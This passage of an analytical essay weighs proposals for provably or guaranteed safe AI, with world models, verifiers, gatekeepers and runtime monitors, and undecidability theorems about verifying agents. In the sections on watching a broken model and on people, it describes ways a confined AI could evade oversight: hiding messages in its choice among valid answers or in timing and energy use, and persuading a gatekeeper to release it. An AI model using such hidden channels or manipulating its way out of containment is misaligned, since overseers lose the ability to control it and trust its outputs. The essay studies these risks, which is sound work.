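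| The record belongs to the person in the bed. | Two patients with the same surname swap beds. |
| *L* is safe for this patient today. | The patient's kidneys have failed since the doctor set it. |
| The pump receives each command once. | A faulty connection repeats the message. |
| The vial holds the drug at the labelled strength. | The pharmacy supplied a stronger solution. |
| The pump delivers the amount commanded. | A worn valve leaks between doses. |
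| The patient gets the drug from nowhere else. | A nurse has also given a tablet. |
| Nobody tampers with the machine. | Someone opens the pump to steal the drug. |

If each assumption holds on a given day with probability 99.9 per cent, all nine hold with probability at least 1 − 9 × 0.001 = 99.1 per cent, whether or not the failures are independent. A hospital with a hundred of these machines would therefore average nearly one broken assumption a day, though most would probably hurt nobody. In the verified distributed systems discussed earlier, most bugs were at the boundary with the network and the disk, which suggests that engineers should look for problems at such boundaries.

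An engineer can replace some of these assumptions with weaker ones. Suppose the pump can be wrong by up to 5 per cent. If the programmer lowers the ceiling from *L* to *L*/1.05, the patient receives at most 1.05 × *L*/1.05 = *L*. With a safe dose of 21 milligrams, the ceiling becomes 20. The new proof assumes only that the pump is accurate to within 5 per cent. This is much more likely to be true than perfect accuracy, and a technician can check it with a measuring cylinder.

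The assumption that *L* is safe for this patient today is much harder to weaken. It contains most of the problem's medical content, and neither a better pump nor a longer proof would help weaken it.

### What is provably impossible

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof to the machines themselves. In their plan, software carries a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications, and powerful hardware will not run software without one. Their "provable contracts" apply the same idea to physical actions, so that a drone or a DNA synthesiser checks for compliance before it acts. An untrusted AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. They note that a checker can be very simple, and cite one of 300 lines of Python.

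They expect this to work against an adversary of any intelligence, because even a very clever AI "can't do what's provably impossible". In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory build it and spread it with drones. The proposal would stop the terrorists at every stage, because the design software, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety.

No intelligence can make a valid proof invalid, but an adversary can try to make one of its assumptions false. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little each time it runs, and eventually this opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logical design would still be correct, because the design contains no capacitor.

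"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" claims that it would be physically impossible for a machine under a provable contract to break it. Yet the paper's list of open problems includes most of what is needed to show this. Researchers still have to bound the error in treating a physical object as a computation, devise sensors that can be trusted, and develop formal models of tampering, ideally with a proof that the device will detect every physically possible attack. Until then, a proof shows only that the machine can't break the contract if the device matches its description.

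Another of their examples shows that the specification can fail too. They report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. An engineer could have correctly proved that nobody could launch a missile without entering the right code.

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems) to support their claim that only proof can guarantee safety. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and a powerful enough AI may well find out how.

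This is right for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, although the violation may be too unlikely to matter. For instance, nobody can prove that an attacker will never get past a lock with a 256-bit key, because the attacker might guess it. There are about 10^77 possible keys, so a billion billion guesses would succeed with a probability of about 10^−59.

The argument is weaker for a physical system, because the axioms don't describe all of it. We can't prove from the three lines of the dispenser's program that the patient gets a safe dose. By the completeness theorem, there is then a mathematical structure in which the program is as written and the patient gets too much, perhaps because the pump doubles every dose. But the real pump may work correctly. So if there is no proof, either the system has a flaw or its description has a gap, and we have to inspect the pump to find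 out which.

### What "guaranteed safe" guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, makes a more careful proposal. A guaranteed safe system has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

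Under the definition, the specification should encode the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound. The world model must cover every future effect of the AI and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible.

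The condition on the world model is the hardest to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that as human drivers get used to self-driving cars, they might drive more aggressively around them. A safety estimate based on how people drove before the cars arrived would no longer hold. The model therefore has to predict how people will respond to the AI, as well as what the AI will do.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, explained the types of guarantee in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The paper grades them on a numbered scale that starts at 0, for systems with no quantitative guarantee.

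- A yes-or-no proof establishes a plain fact about the model, such as that two subsystems never run at the same time.
- A sound bound, at levels 8 and 9, puts a proved limit on a probability. In Ammann's example, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that a subsystem's temperature will exceed 15°C while it operates.
- At levels 6 and 7, the verifier calculates an estimate, and the proof shows only that the estimate would reach a valid bound given enough computing. At any particular moment it may be too low, because the calculation may not yet have come across some important group of cases.

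The difference between the last two matters a great deal for rare disasters. Suppose the dispenser's verifier samples simulated patients and hasn't yet sampled one who takes a certain antidepressant. Its current estimate of the risk may be far too low, even though more sampling would eventually correct it.

All of these guarantees are relative to the world model. A proved bound of one in a million limits the probability of violating the specification only within that model. The chance that the model is wrong is a further risk, as it was in the calculations of Ord and colleagues.

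Hibbard's three reasons make it harder to build the world model. But a guarantee of this kind allows for uncertainty, as Nayebi's theorem about corrigible agents does, so they don't refute it.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing Python programs, made this objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. After describing the world model, the specification and the verifier, he said that "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone now has to convince him that the world model matches the real world. He would rather they list the specific things that could go wrong and ask directly why each would or wouldn't happen.

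Andrew Dickson had made a similar case in 2024, in passages that Ammann quotes. He argued that any guarantees would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example was the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer wouldn't short-circuit. He also thought that a proof about physical events would need detailed, complete data on the starting conditions.

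Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but she says the model needs to be accurate and doesn't have to be exact. A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature is 31. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, which means it includes everything that can really happen and probably a good deal that can't.

A calculation for the dispenser shows how this works. Suppose it gives 10 milligrams every hour, and the patient's body clears some fraction *r* of the drug between doses. If *A* is the amount in the body just after one dose, the amount just after the next is

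(1 − *r*) · *A* + 10

Nobody knows *r* exactly, and it may change from hour to hour. The proof assumes only that *r* never falls below 0.1. If *A* is at most 100 milligrams, the next amount is at most 0.9 × 100 + 10 = 100. By induction, a patient who starts at or below 100 milligrams never exceeds that amount. The proof doesn't need the exact starting amount or clearance rate, so Dickson's demand for complete data is too strong. The bound is sound but loose, since a patient who clears 30 per cent an hour will level off at about 33 milligrams.

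The proof applies only to patients who clear at least a tenth of the drug every hour. Someone with damaged kidneys who clears 5 per cent an hour, and who starts with none of the drug, will pass 100 milligrams at the fourteenth dose. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty has moved, from establishing that "this patient will never have more than 100 milligrams in the body" to establishing that "this patient clears at least a tenth of the drug every hour", which a doctor can check with blood tests. Moving a difficulty is worthwhile when the new question is easier to answer than the old one, and the disagreement is about how often that happens.

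This happens quite often for a pump. Listing the dangers directly would also work for a pump. But a world model is a kind of list too, and a checker can find consequences of it that its authors missed, like the smart home's refusal to evacuate. Nobody has suggested a short list of checkable assumptions that covers everything a superhuman agent with internet access might do.

Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and Ammann gives this simulation as an example of a good model. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, and the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot can beat most people, but Ammann admits that the approximation has no certified bound on its error. The robot is therefore evidence that a rough model can be useful, but it gives little reason to think that a sound one is within reach.

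### Watching for a broken model

Ammann's second line of defence is a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a more cautious system if they disagree. This would work well for the kidney patient, who has about 67 milligrams in the body after the eighth dose, while the model predicts at most 57 for anyone who started at zero. Even a sensor that can be wrong by up to 5 milligrams either way would reveal the problem six doses before the limit.

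A reply to Ammann, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had a guarantee. This isn't quite fair, because the guarantee depends on an assumption about the patient and the monitor checks that assumption. Neither can replace the other. The reply's objection to the name "guaranteed safe" is stronger, since most people would take it to mean that no monitor was necessary.

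Dickson had also predicted that guarantees would hold only for short periods. Ammann thinks short periods may be enough, and describes a design with two controllers. The advanced controller may take any action as long as the simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. To let the AI hold that speed for another half-second, which uses up 10 metres, the verifier only has to confirm that the next 50 metres are clear, without predicting the whole journey.

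Both ideas work only if problems develop slowly enough for someone to notice and there is a safe state to return to. The car can stop, and so can the dispenser, though stopping it leaves the patient in pain. An agent that has deceived someone into signing away a house has no similar safe state to return to, and if the deception is good, the monitor will detect nothing unusual until much later.

### Estimates, attackers and DNA

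Dickson complained that advocates of guaranteed safety expect proofs of "failure rates of 0%" for complex AI in the physical world. Ammann replied that this is a false choice between total certainty and mere estimates. She is right about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose definition explicitly allows probability bounds. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro's paper much better. They write about ensuring that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons", and mention probability mainly as a topic for further research.

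But loose bounds on the chance of failure are much less useful when an attacker is trying to cause it. A 1 per cent chance of overheating may be acceptable in a machine that nobody is trying to break. If a DNA synthesiser has an independent 1 per cent chance of making a forbidden pathogen at each attempt, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Both the bound and the doubt about the model would have to be very close to zero.

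The DNA synthesiser became the main test case in this debate. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be proposing that the machine prove each sequence safe for humans, and said this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

In a comment on Ammann's article, Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never meant this. A biosafety board would draw up a list of allowed sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This answers the biology objection, because checking whether a sequence is on a list is as easy to specify as the dispenser's dose limit. The misreading is understandable, though, because their paper said that design software should refuse to produce anything not "provably safe for humans". The list also has drawbacks. The machine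 can't make anything new until the board approves it, and the board has to consider whether someone could join several permitted fragments into a forbidden sequence.

Ammann prefers to use biology, but less of it than the critics supposed. To show that a virus can't infect people, she would model each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair lets the virus in. This is difficult, but it avoids the impossible task of simulating a whole body. Because the test overapproximates the danger, it would also forbid some helpful gene therapies. It covers only one route to harm, so a sequence that codes for a toxin or a disease of wheat could pass. A verifier would also need a proved bound on the error of the protein models, and Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

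Dickson also asked how the buyer of a machine like this could know that the proof, even if flawless, describes the physical machine, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. Ammann would attach the proof to the system with a cryptographic signature, but concedes that people would also have to trust the hardware. A signature can show that nobody has altered the certificate or the software, but not that the chip has no extra capacitor, so Dickson is right that somebody has to inspect the factory or the machine.

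### Is an unproved system unsafe?

Omohundro thinks Hatfield-Dodds has the argument backwards. He argues that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness, though he doesn't claim that formal methods make safety easy. He blames today's insecure software on a long tradition of scepticism about formal methods, and says that a 1979 article, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, set the field back by decades.

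This argument is more persuasive than the general claim that unproved systems fail. Ordinary software gets by without proofs partly because few people are looking for its flaws, and that would change if tireless expert attackers became cheap. This is a strong reason to prove whatever can be proved, especially for software that attackers can reach only through a network. But the same attackers would also look for false assumptions in the proofs, so his argument doesn't show that proved systems would be safe.

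Omohundro and Hatfield-Dodds agree that nobody is likely to verify the inner workings of a large language model. Omohundro would put a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI must supply a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets nothing through until it has checked the proof. Hatfield-Dodds had objected that restricting AI to answering questions is unstable, because anyone can write a short loop that asks the AI what to do next and then does it. A gatekeeper would stop that loop only if the loop had to pass through it. Omohundro accepts that even models small enough for a phone may become dangerous, so gatekeepers would have to guard the world's synthesisers, power stations and bank accounts, no matter which AI was trying to use them.

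### Where people come in

Ammann says the approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless there are so many people that their differences average out. She doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

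Ammann also sets an upper limit on the AI's capabilities. Guaranteed safe methods are for systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm but couldn't discover and exploit new physical principles by thought and simulation alone. Hibbard's point about unsettled physics hardly matters for a pump, but it matters here because an agent that understood physics better than its verifiers could find actions that their world model doesn't contain. Ammann deals with this by leaving such agents out of scope.

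Hatfield-Dodds, who appears to have written the reply, objects that advocates talk about closed and well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the dangers of powerful AI in general when they discuss importance. He allows that these are often different people. Ammann's best answer is that verified power grids and software would make a dangerous AI less able to do damage, whoever built it. That seems right, and the protection would be valuable, but it would not be evidence that the AI's conduct is good.

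Ammann's proposal is meant to protect people from an AI that might manipulate them. A clever AI could hide a message in its choice of answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, choosing one of them can convey ten bits of information. Ammann therefore suggests asking for a proof that the solution is both correct and unique. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If uniqueness is too strict a requirement, the verifier could limit the number of bits instead.

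A commenter pointed out that this method assumes people are safe from manipulation by messages below a certain length. Nobody knows what that length is. The commenter also noted that an AI might send extra information through the time it takes to answer or the energy it uses. The method works by preventing conversation, so it could suit an AI that schedules trains, but an assistant limited to one bit per question can't explain a diagnosis to a patient.

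Ethical properties mostly concern how an agent treats particular people, often in words. Whether an agent "never deceives its user", for example, depends on what a particular user, such as a nurse, will conclude from what it says. Ammann acknowledges that guaranteed safe AI is least suited to this sort of case. The approach is therefore a good reply to the claim that nothing useful can be proved about AI in the physical world, but not to Hibbard's doubts about proving a superhuman agent ethical.

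### The British programme

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directs the programme. Its research area goes back to *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), which proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. Among other things, the programme pays researchers to develop a modelling language that can express several kinds of uncertainty at once.

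Replying to Ammann, the critic called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the paper was then less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that would test it. That defence was reasonable in early 2025, but it weakens with each year without a convincing demonstration.

In August 2026, ARIA reorganised its research areas, which it calls opportunity spaces, and merged Mathematics for Safe AI into one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA states that the remit continues in full, for both future programmes and smaller grants, and that the change affected no active funding. In early October 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed Safeguarded AI as an open programme with open funding. The reorganisation therefore doesn't show that ARIA has given up on the idea, or that the idea has succeeded technically.

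Dalrymple directs the best-known effort to build safety guarantees for AI, but he is pessimistic about the timing. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* relayed a Guardian interview in which he said that people can't assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science needed to make sure of it is "not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". The next best thing, he said, is to control the systems and limit the damage. That is compatible with his programme, because a gatekeeper is meant to contain an AI that nobody trusts.

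## Undecidability: what the impossibility theorems rule out

Dalrymple worries that the science won't be developed in time. Other researchers believe it can never be developed, because of theorems by Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and later logicians about the limits of proof and computation. The theorems are sound, and they apply even to very simple ethical rules. However, most of them concern judging every possible agent, whereas a developer has to judge only the agent it wants to build.

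### An agent whose safety depends on another program

In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own text, then runs forever if the answer is "it halts" and halts if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer about this program would be wrong.

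The result carries over to ethics. Let *M* be any program, and build an agent around it:

```
simulate M, one step at a time, with no outside effects
if M halts: commit the forbidden act
```

The forbidden act can be anything that people have specified exactly, such as commanding ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. If *M* halts, the agent commits the act, so it is unsafe. If *M* never halts, the agent simulates forever and never reaches its second line, so it is safe.

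Suppose a verifier could take any agent and always answer correctly whether it would ever commit the forbidden act. We could then find out whether any program *M* halts by building the agent around *M* and submitting it to the verifier, because the agent would be unsafe exactly when *M* halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no such verifier exists.

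The agent can be very hard to judge even though it isn't intelligent. Let *M* search through the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Mathematicians have been trying to determine whether such a number exists since 1742. A verifier that worked for all agents would settle the question without any new mathematics.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. His theorem concerns the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input and on which inputs it never gives one. Let *P* be any set of such functions, except the empty set and the set of all functions that programs can compute. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its function belongs to *P*. Any exact rule about an agent's outputs defines such a set if at least one program would obey it and at least one would break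 it. "Never commands more than the safe dose" is an example of such a rule.

A more intelligent verifier would face the same limit. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligent machines are physical devices, which according to present physics can compute only what a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the idealised computer, with unlimited memory, that these theorems describe. A quantum computer may be faster on some problems, but it can't solve the halting problem.

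### Judging one agent

Fox also stresses that Rice's theorem doesn't stop anyone from showing that a particular function has a particular property. A question about a single agent is never undecidable, because either the program that always prints "safe" or the program that always prints "unsafe" answers it correctly. The difficulty is knowing which of the two programs is correct.

For some agents this is easy. Suppose an agent has a planner, which may be any program whatever, and a fixed list of permitted acts:

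```
a = the planner's proposal
if a is on the list: do a
else: do nothing
```

The agent carries out the planner's proposal if it is on the list of permitted acts, and does nothing if it isn't or if the planner never makes one. The agent therefore never does anything off the list, even if its planner contains the agent built around *M*. The proof doesn't show that the list is a good one, or that permitted acts can't add up to a harmful plan. It also assumes that the planner has no other way of affecting the world.

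A verifier can check whether an agent has this form by reading its program. Such a verifier is sound, meaning it never certifies an agent that could act off the list, but it is incomplete because it rejects safe agents that have some other form. Rice's theorem does not rule out this verifier, because it applies only to verifiers that are sound, complete and always give an answer. A developer whose agent fails the check can redesign the agent.

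The redesign may sacrifice very little. If an agent never does anything off the list, but nobody can prove it, adding the filter makes the proof easy without changing what the agent does, since there is never anything to block. So for a rule like this one, Rice's theorem doesn't rule out any safe behaviour.

That argument works only for rules that a program can check before each act, such as a dose limit. "Never deceives its user" isn't such a rule, because deception is hard to define and detect, a difficulty that Rice's theorem doesn't address.

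### Safe agents that have no proof

Gödel's incompleteness theorems come closer to showing that a particular agent can't be proved safe. Let *F* be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. Gödel proved in 1931 that some statements in the language of *F* have neither a proof nor a disproof in *F*, and that *F* can't prove its own consistency.

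To apply this to an agent, let *M* search through all the proofs in *F* for a contradiction, and halt if it finds one. If *F* is consistent, *M* never halts and the agent built around it is safe. But the agent's safety cannot be proved in *F*, because that would amount to proving in *F* that *F* is consistent, which is impossible.

They can prove it in a slightly stronger system, though. Anyone who relies on proofs in *F* presumably believes that *F* is consistent. If they add this belief as an axiom, the proof takes a few lines. The stronger system will have its own unprovable agent, but again only one constructed for the purpose. To justify Hibbard's suggestion that ethical properties of superhuman AI may be forever unprovable from these examples, one would have to show that every useful superhuman agent resembles them. Gödel's theorems give no reason to think so. Löb's theorem, a related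 result, is a bigger problem for an agent that has to trust its successor's proofs.

Some uses of Gödel in this debate are only analogies. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider compares Gödel's unprovable statements with the command "Disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey, and infers that explicit control of AI is flawed. But this command is inconsistent, like Asimov's first law in the hitman case, so we can't infer anything from it about commands that an agent can obey.

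### Legg's theorem about prediction

In his 2006 sketch "Unprovability of Friendly AI", Legg tried unsuccessfully to apply incompleteness directly to AI safety. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Artir's blog Nintil, Legg reasoned that a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, and that Gödel's results rule out such a proof. His related theorem about prediction does hold, and its proof is worth following because it concerns individual systems.

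In this theorem, a predictor is a program that reads the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

For any predictor, we can construct a sequence that it never learns by making each digit the opposite of what it predicts. A program can generate this sequence using the predictor and a few extra instructions, say 1,000 bits of them, so the sequence is at most 1,000 bits more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of at least *n* − 1,000 bits itself.

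Now suppose that a formal system *F*, which proves only true statements, could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million. A short program could find that predictor by going through the proofs in *F* one by one, then run it. If the rules of *F* and the search take 1,000 bits, and the number one million takes 20, this program is about 1,020 bits long. But it makes the same predictions as the predictor it found, so by the previous result it must be at least 999,000 bits long. This is a contradiction, so *F* contains no such proof for any predictor.

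Legg's result is thus stronger than Rice's theorem in one respect. Beyond a certain level of power, *F* can't prove that any particular predictor has reached that level, although such predictors exist. But the level is extreme, because the sequences a predictor must learn include some that take an enormous amount of computation to produce. An AI could be superhuman without reaching it.

The theorem also concerns power rather than safety. The commenter on Nintil pointed out that we could assume that an AI is powerful and try to prove that it is safe. The agent with the permitted list is a simple example, since it never takes an action that isn't on the list, however powerful its planner is. Artir replied that he still saw a big gap between theorems about simple agents in simple situations and a proof that a full general AI is friendly. That gap is real, but neither Legg's theorem nor Gödel's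 implies that it can't be closed.

### Containment and the traits of machines

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) applied the halting problem to containing a superintelligent AI. In Haider's account, they consider a program *R* that acts on a description *D* of the whole state of the world. They assume that *R* can simulate any other program and includes at least one operation that harms people. An algorithm that could determine, for every *R* and *D*, whether *R* would carry out that operation could also solve the halting problem.

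The theorem rules out a guard that stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one through. It doesn't rule out perfect containment. A guard that lets no program run contains every AI perfectly, though it is useless, and a more useful guard could let through only agents with a suitable filter. Haider concludes that perfect containment is impossible and that people should turn to risk management with a small but non-zero error rate. That advice may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

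Fox objects to Alfonseca and colleagues for a different reason. Rice's theorem applies only to what he calls semantic traits, which depend entirely on what a program computes. If two programs give the same output for every input, either both have a given semantic trait or neither does. He calls traits that depend on how the program works syntactic. Some of these are easy to decide, such as whether a Turing machine has exactly ten internal states, which we can determine by counting them.

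He argues that the traits people care about are probably syntactic. Suppose a program writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then gives a harmless answer. Its output reveals nothing, but anyone watching its memory could read the secret, so the program isn't contained. Morality may also depend on speed. In his example, a self-driving bus carrying twenty children has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that computes the right choice too slowly will drive off the cliff. He therefore conjectures that every moral machine must finish within some time limit, which would make morality a syntactic trait.

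Fox says that this doesn't make morality decidable. He proves that some syntactic traits are also undecidable, including any formed by adding a finite number of programs to a semantic trait that at least one program satisfies. He concludes that the question remains open until someone defines morality more precisely.

Another version of the agent built around *M* rules out most of that possibility. Take a moral and prompt agent, and have it simulate *M* for *n* steps before acting on an input of *n* characters. If *M* halts within those steps, the agent commits the forbidden act. Otherwise it behaves as before. The new agent always finishes on time, provided the time limit leaves room for the simulation. If *M* halts after a million steps, the agent commits the forbidden act on every input of at least a million characters. If *M* never halts, the agent remains moral. An algorithm that could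 recognise every moral and prompt agent would therefore solve the halting problem.

So Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't settle the matter, but a direct reduction does, for any definition of morality that forbids at least one act on inputs of every length. He also cites Yudkowsky's experiments, in which a person playing a confined AI persuaded the gatekeeper to release it three times out of five, as a reason to suspect that containment is undecidable. The experiments are evidence that containment is difficult in practice, but they have no bearing on whether an algorithm can decide containment.

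### Programs that always halt, and finite machines

One might try to avoid the halting problem by building AI only from programs that are certain to halt. Melo and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, using components that people have already checked.

Knowing that an agent halts isn't enough by itself. The agent that simulates *M* for *n* steps halts on every input, yet no algorithm can judge all agents of that kind. Checking components helps more, but only if the engineer checks the right property. An operation that gives a patient 5 milligrams may be harmless once and fatal after a hundred repetitions. If each operation instead preserves an invariant, as the dispenser's commands preserved its daily limit, then every sequence of operations does too. This method works well for a dispenser, but it is much harder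 to see what the checked components of a learned system would be. Each multiplication inside a neural network halts and gives the right product, but we can't infer from this whether the network gives good advice.

Hibbard's point that such questions are decidable with unlimited computing assumes that the agent and its surroundings are finite in size. To see why it is right, suppose a closed machine has *N* possible states and each state determines the next. If it hasn't halted after *N* steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will cycle forever. Running it for *N* steps therefore shows whether it halts.

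A ten-bit memory has 1,024 states, which are easy to list. A one-kilobyte memory has 2^8192, or about 10^2,466, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Describing Hibbard's agent and its surroundings would take vastly more than a kilobyte, and a verifier inside the same world can't have enough memory to list all of that world's states.

Because the world is finite, the practical obstacle is the amount of work verification takes, rather than undecidability. That work doesn't depend only on the number of states. The dispenser's proof takes three short cases whether doses are stored in ten bits or ten thousand. A proof is short when the design has a structure that the proof can use, and exhaustive search doesn't use that structure.

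### The 2026 argument about fixed systems

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to rule out all of these escapes at once. He claims that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", meaning that no verifier can do all three of the following: certify only safe systems, certify every safe system, and finish in a reasonable time. The article is a single-author preprint from June 2026, and it combines well-known theorems with conclusions that need more scrutiny.

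He begins with fixed systems, which don't modify themselves. If their inputs are unlimited, he relies on Rice's and Gödel's theorems. His account of Gödel depends on a supposed dilemma between first-order logic, which can make statements about all numbers, and second-order logic, which can also make statements about all sets of numbers. He argues that first-order logic has complete rules of proof but is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and that second-order logic is strong enough but has no complete rules.

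This is a mistake, because logicians normally state Peano arithmetic as a first-order theory, and a first-order theory can be incomplete. The rules of first-order logic are complete in the sense that they can derive everything that follows from the axioms, but Gödel's 1931 theorem shows that the axioms of arithmetic don't settle every question about numbers. The incompleteness theorem still holds, but there is no dilemma, and engineers can use first-order arithmetic to prove things about programs.

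Gumbau Mezquita also uses arithmetic to separate general AI from narrow AI. He says narrow systems work within decidable logics, such as the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. A system becomes Turing-complete (able, with enough memory, to run any program), in his account, once it has repeated multiplication of whole numbers. By that standard, a program that repeatedly multiplies whole numbers to calculate compound interest would count as general. But a proof depends on how the program works, and people can verify a program that multiplies whole numbers.

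For finite systems, he turns to a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as memory cells and their order. For any program *M*, we can write a first-order sentence that describes a complete, halting run of *M*. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if *M* halts. An algorithm that could determine which sentences are true in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can even list all of these sentences.

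Gumbau Mezquita takes the finite structures to be possible hardware configurations. In a corollary, he states that safety is decidable on one fixed configuration, by exhaustive search, but not on all finite configurations. He uses this result against Melo and colleagues, arguing that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee covering whatever configuration it creates next.

But "all finite configurations" includes ones larger than any computer that could exist. If we set an upper limit, such as the most memory people could build from the matter in the solar system, there are finitely many configurations and the question is decidable again, though a search would take far too much computation to be practical. More importantly, an engineer can prove some statements for every finite size at once, as in the dispenser's proof by induction, which covered any number of commands. Trakhtenbrot's theorem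 rules out a method that works for every sentence, but it doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's claim that a certificate for a bounded domain "cannot be universal".

He also argues that verifying a single finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general solution. He then claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, as is usually assumed, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential. This overstates the result, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and many running times fall between polynomial and exponential.

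Even the correct version concerns the worst specifications anyone could write, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that not every specification is intractable. An engineer who wants a proof will avoid the hard ones if possible. Gumbau Mezquita describes this kind of compromise when he discusses systems that must attach a proof of safety before acting, like the ones Tegmark and Omohundro propose. The check is fast, but the system can't take a safe action if its proof would be too long. Giving up completeness to keep the other two properties is usually the right choice when a wrong certificate could be disastrous.

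### The 2026 argument about systems that change

The more original part of the preprint concerns an AI that rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as an update rule, an algorithm that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor. He assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, and that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after the update. He also assumes the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

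He proves that, under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update leaves its status (safe or unsafe) unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, that of keeping the same status under this update. The theorem applies because the property depends only on a program's behaviour and holds for some programs but not all. The program that never gives any output has the property, and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it.

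The proof works, but its assumptions are more restrictive than they look. One is that a silent program counts as unsafe, which is odd because a program that never does anything will never commit a forbidden act. Adjusting the proof could probably fix this. The assumption that the update rule damages at least one safe program matters more, because a careful designer would look for a rule that damages none, and the theorem doesn't apply to such a rule.

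Gumbau Mezquita concludes from the theorem that even if we know a system is safe, no algorithm can determine whether it will still be safe after the next update. His own example refutes this. A program in the example counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one to input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right for these programs. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because no algorithm can determine which programs were safe before the update.

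A different update rule does give the result he wanted. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with 0 or 1 and never commits the forbidden act. For any *M*, we can write a safe program that answers 1 on input *n* if *M* halts at exactly step *n*, and 0 otherwise. The update rule replaces a program with a successor that, on input *n*, computes the old program's answers to inputs 0 through *n*, commits the forbidden act if any of them is 1, and otherwise answers 0. The successor of our program is safe exactly when *M* never halts, so no algorithm can determine for every safe program whether this rule gives it a safe successor.

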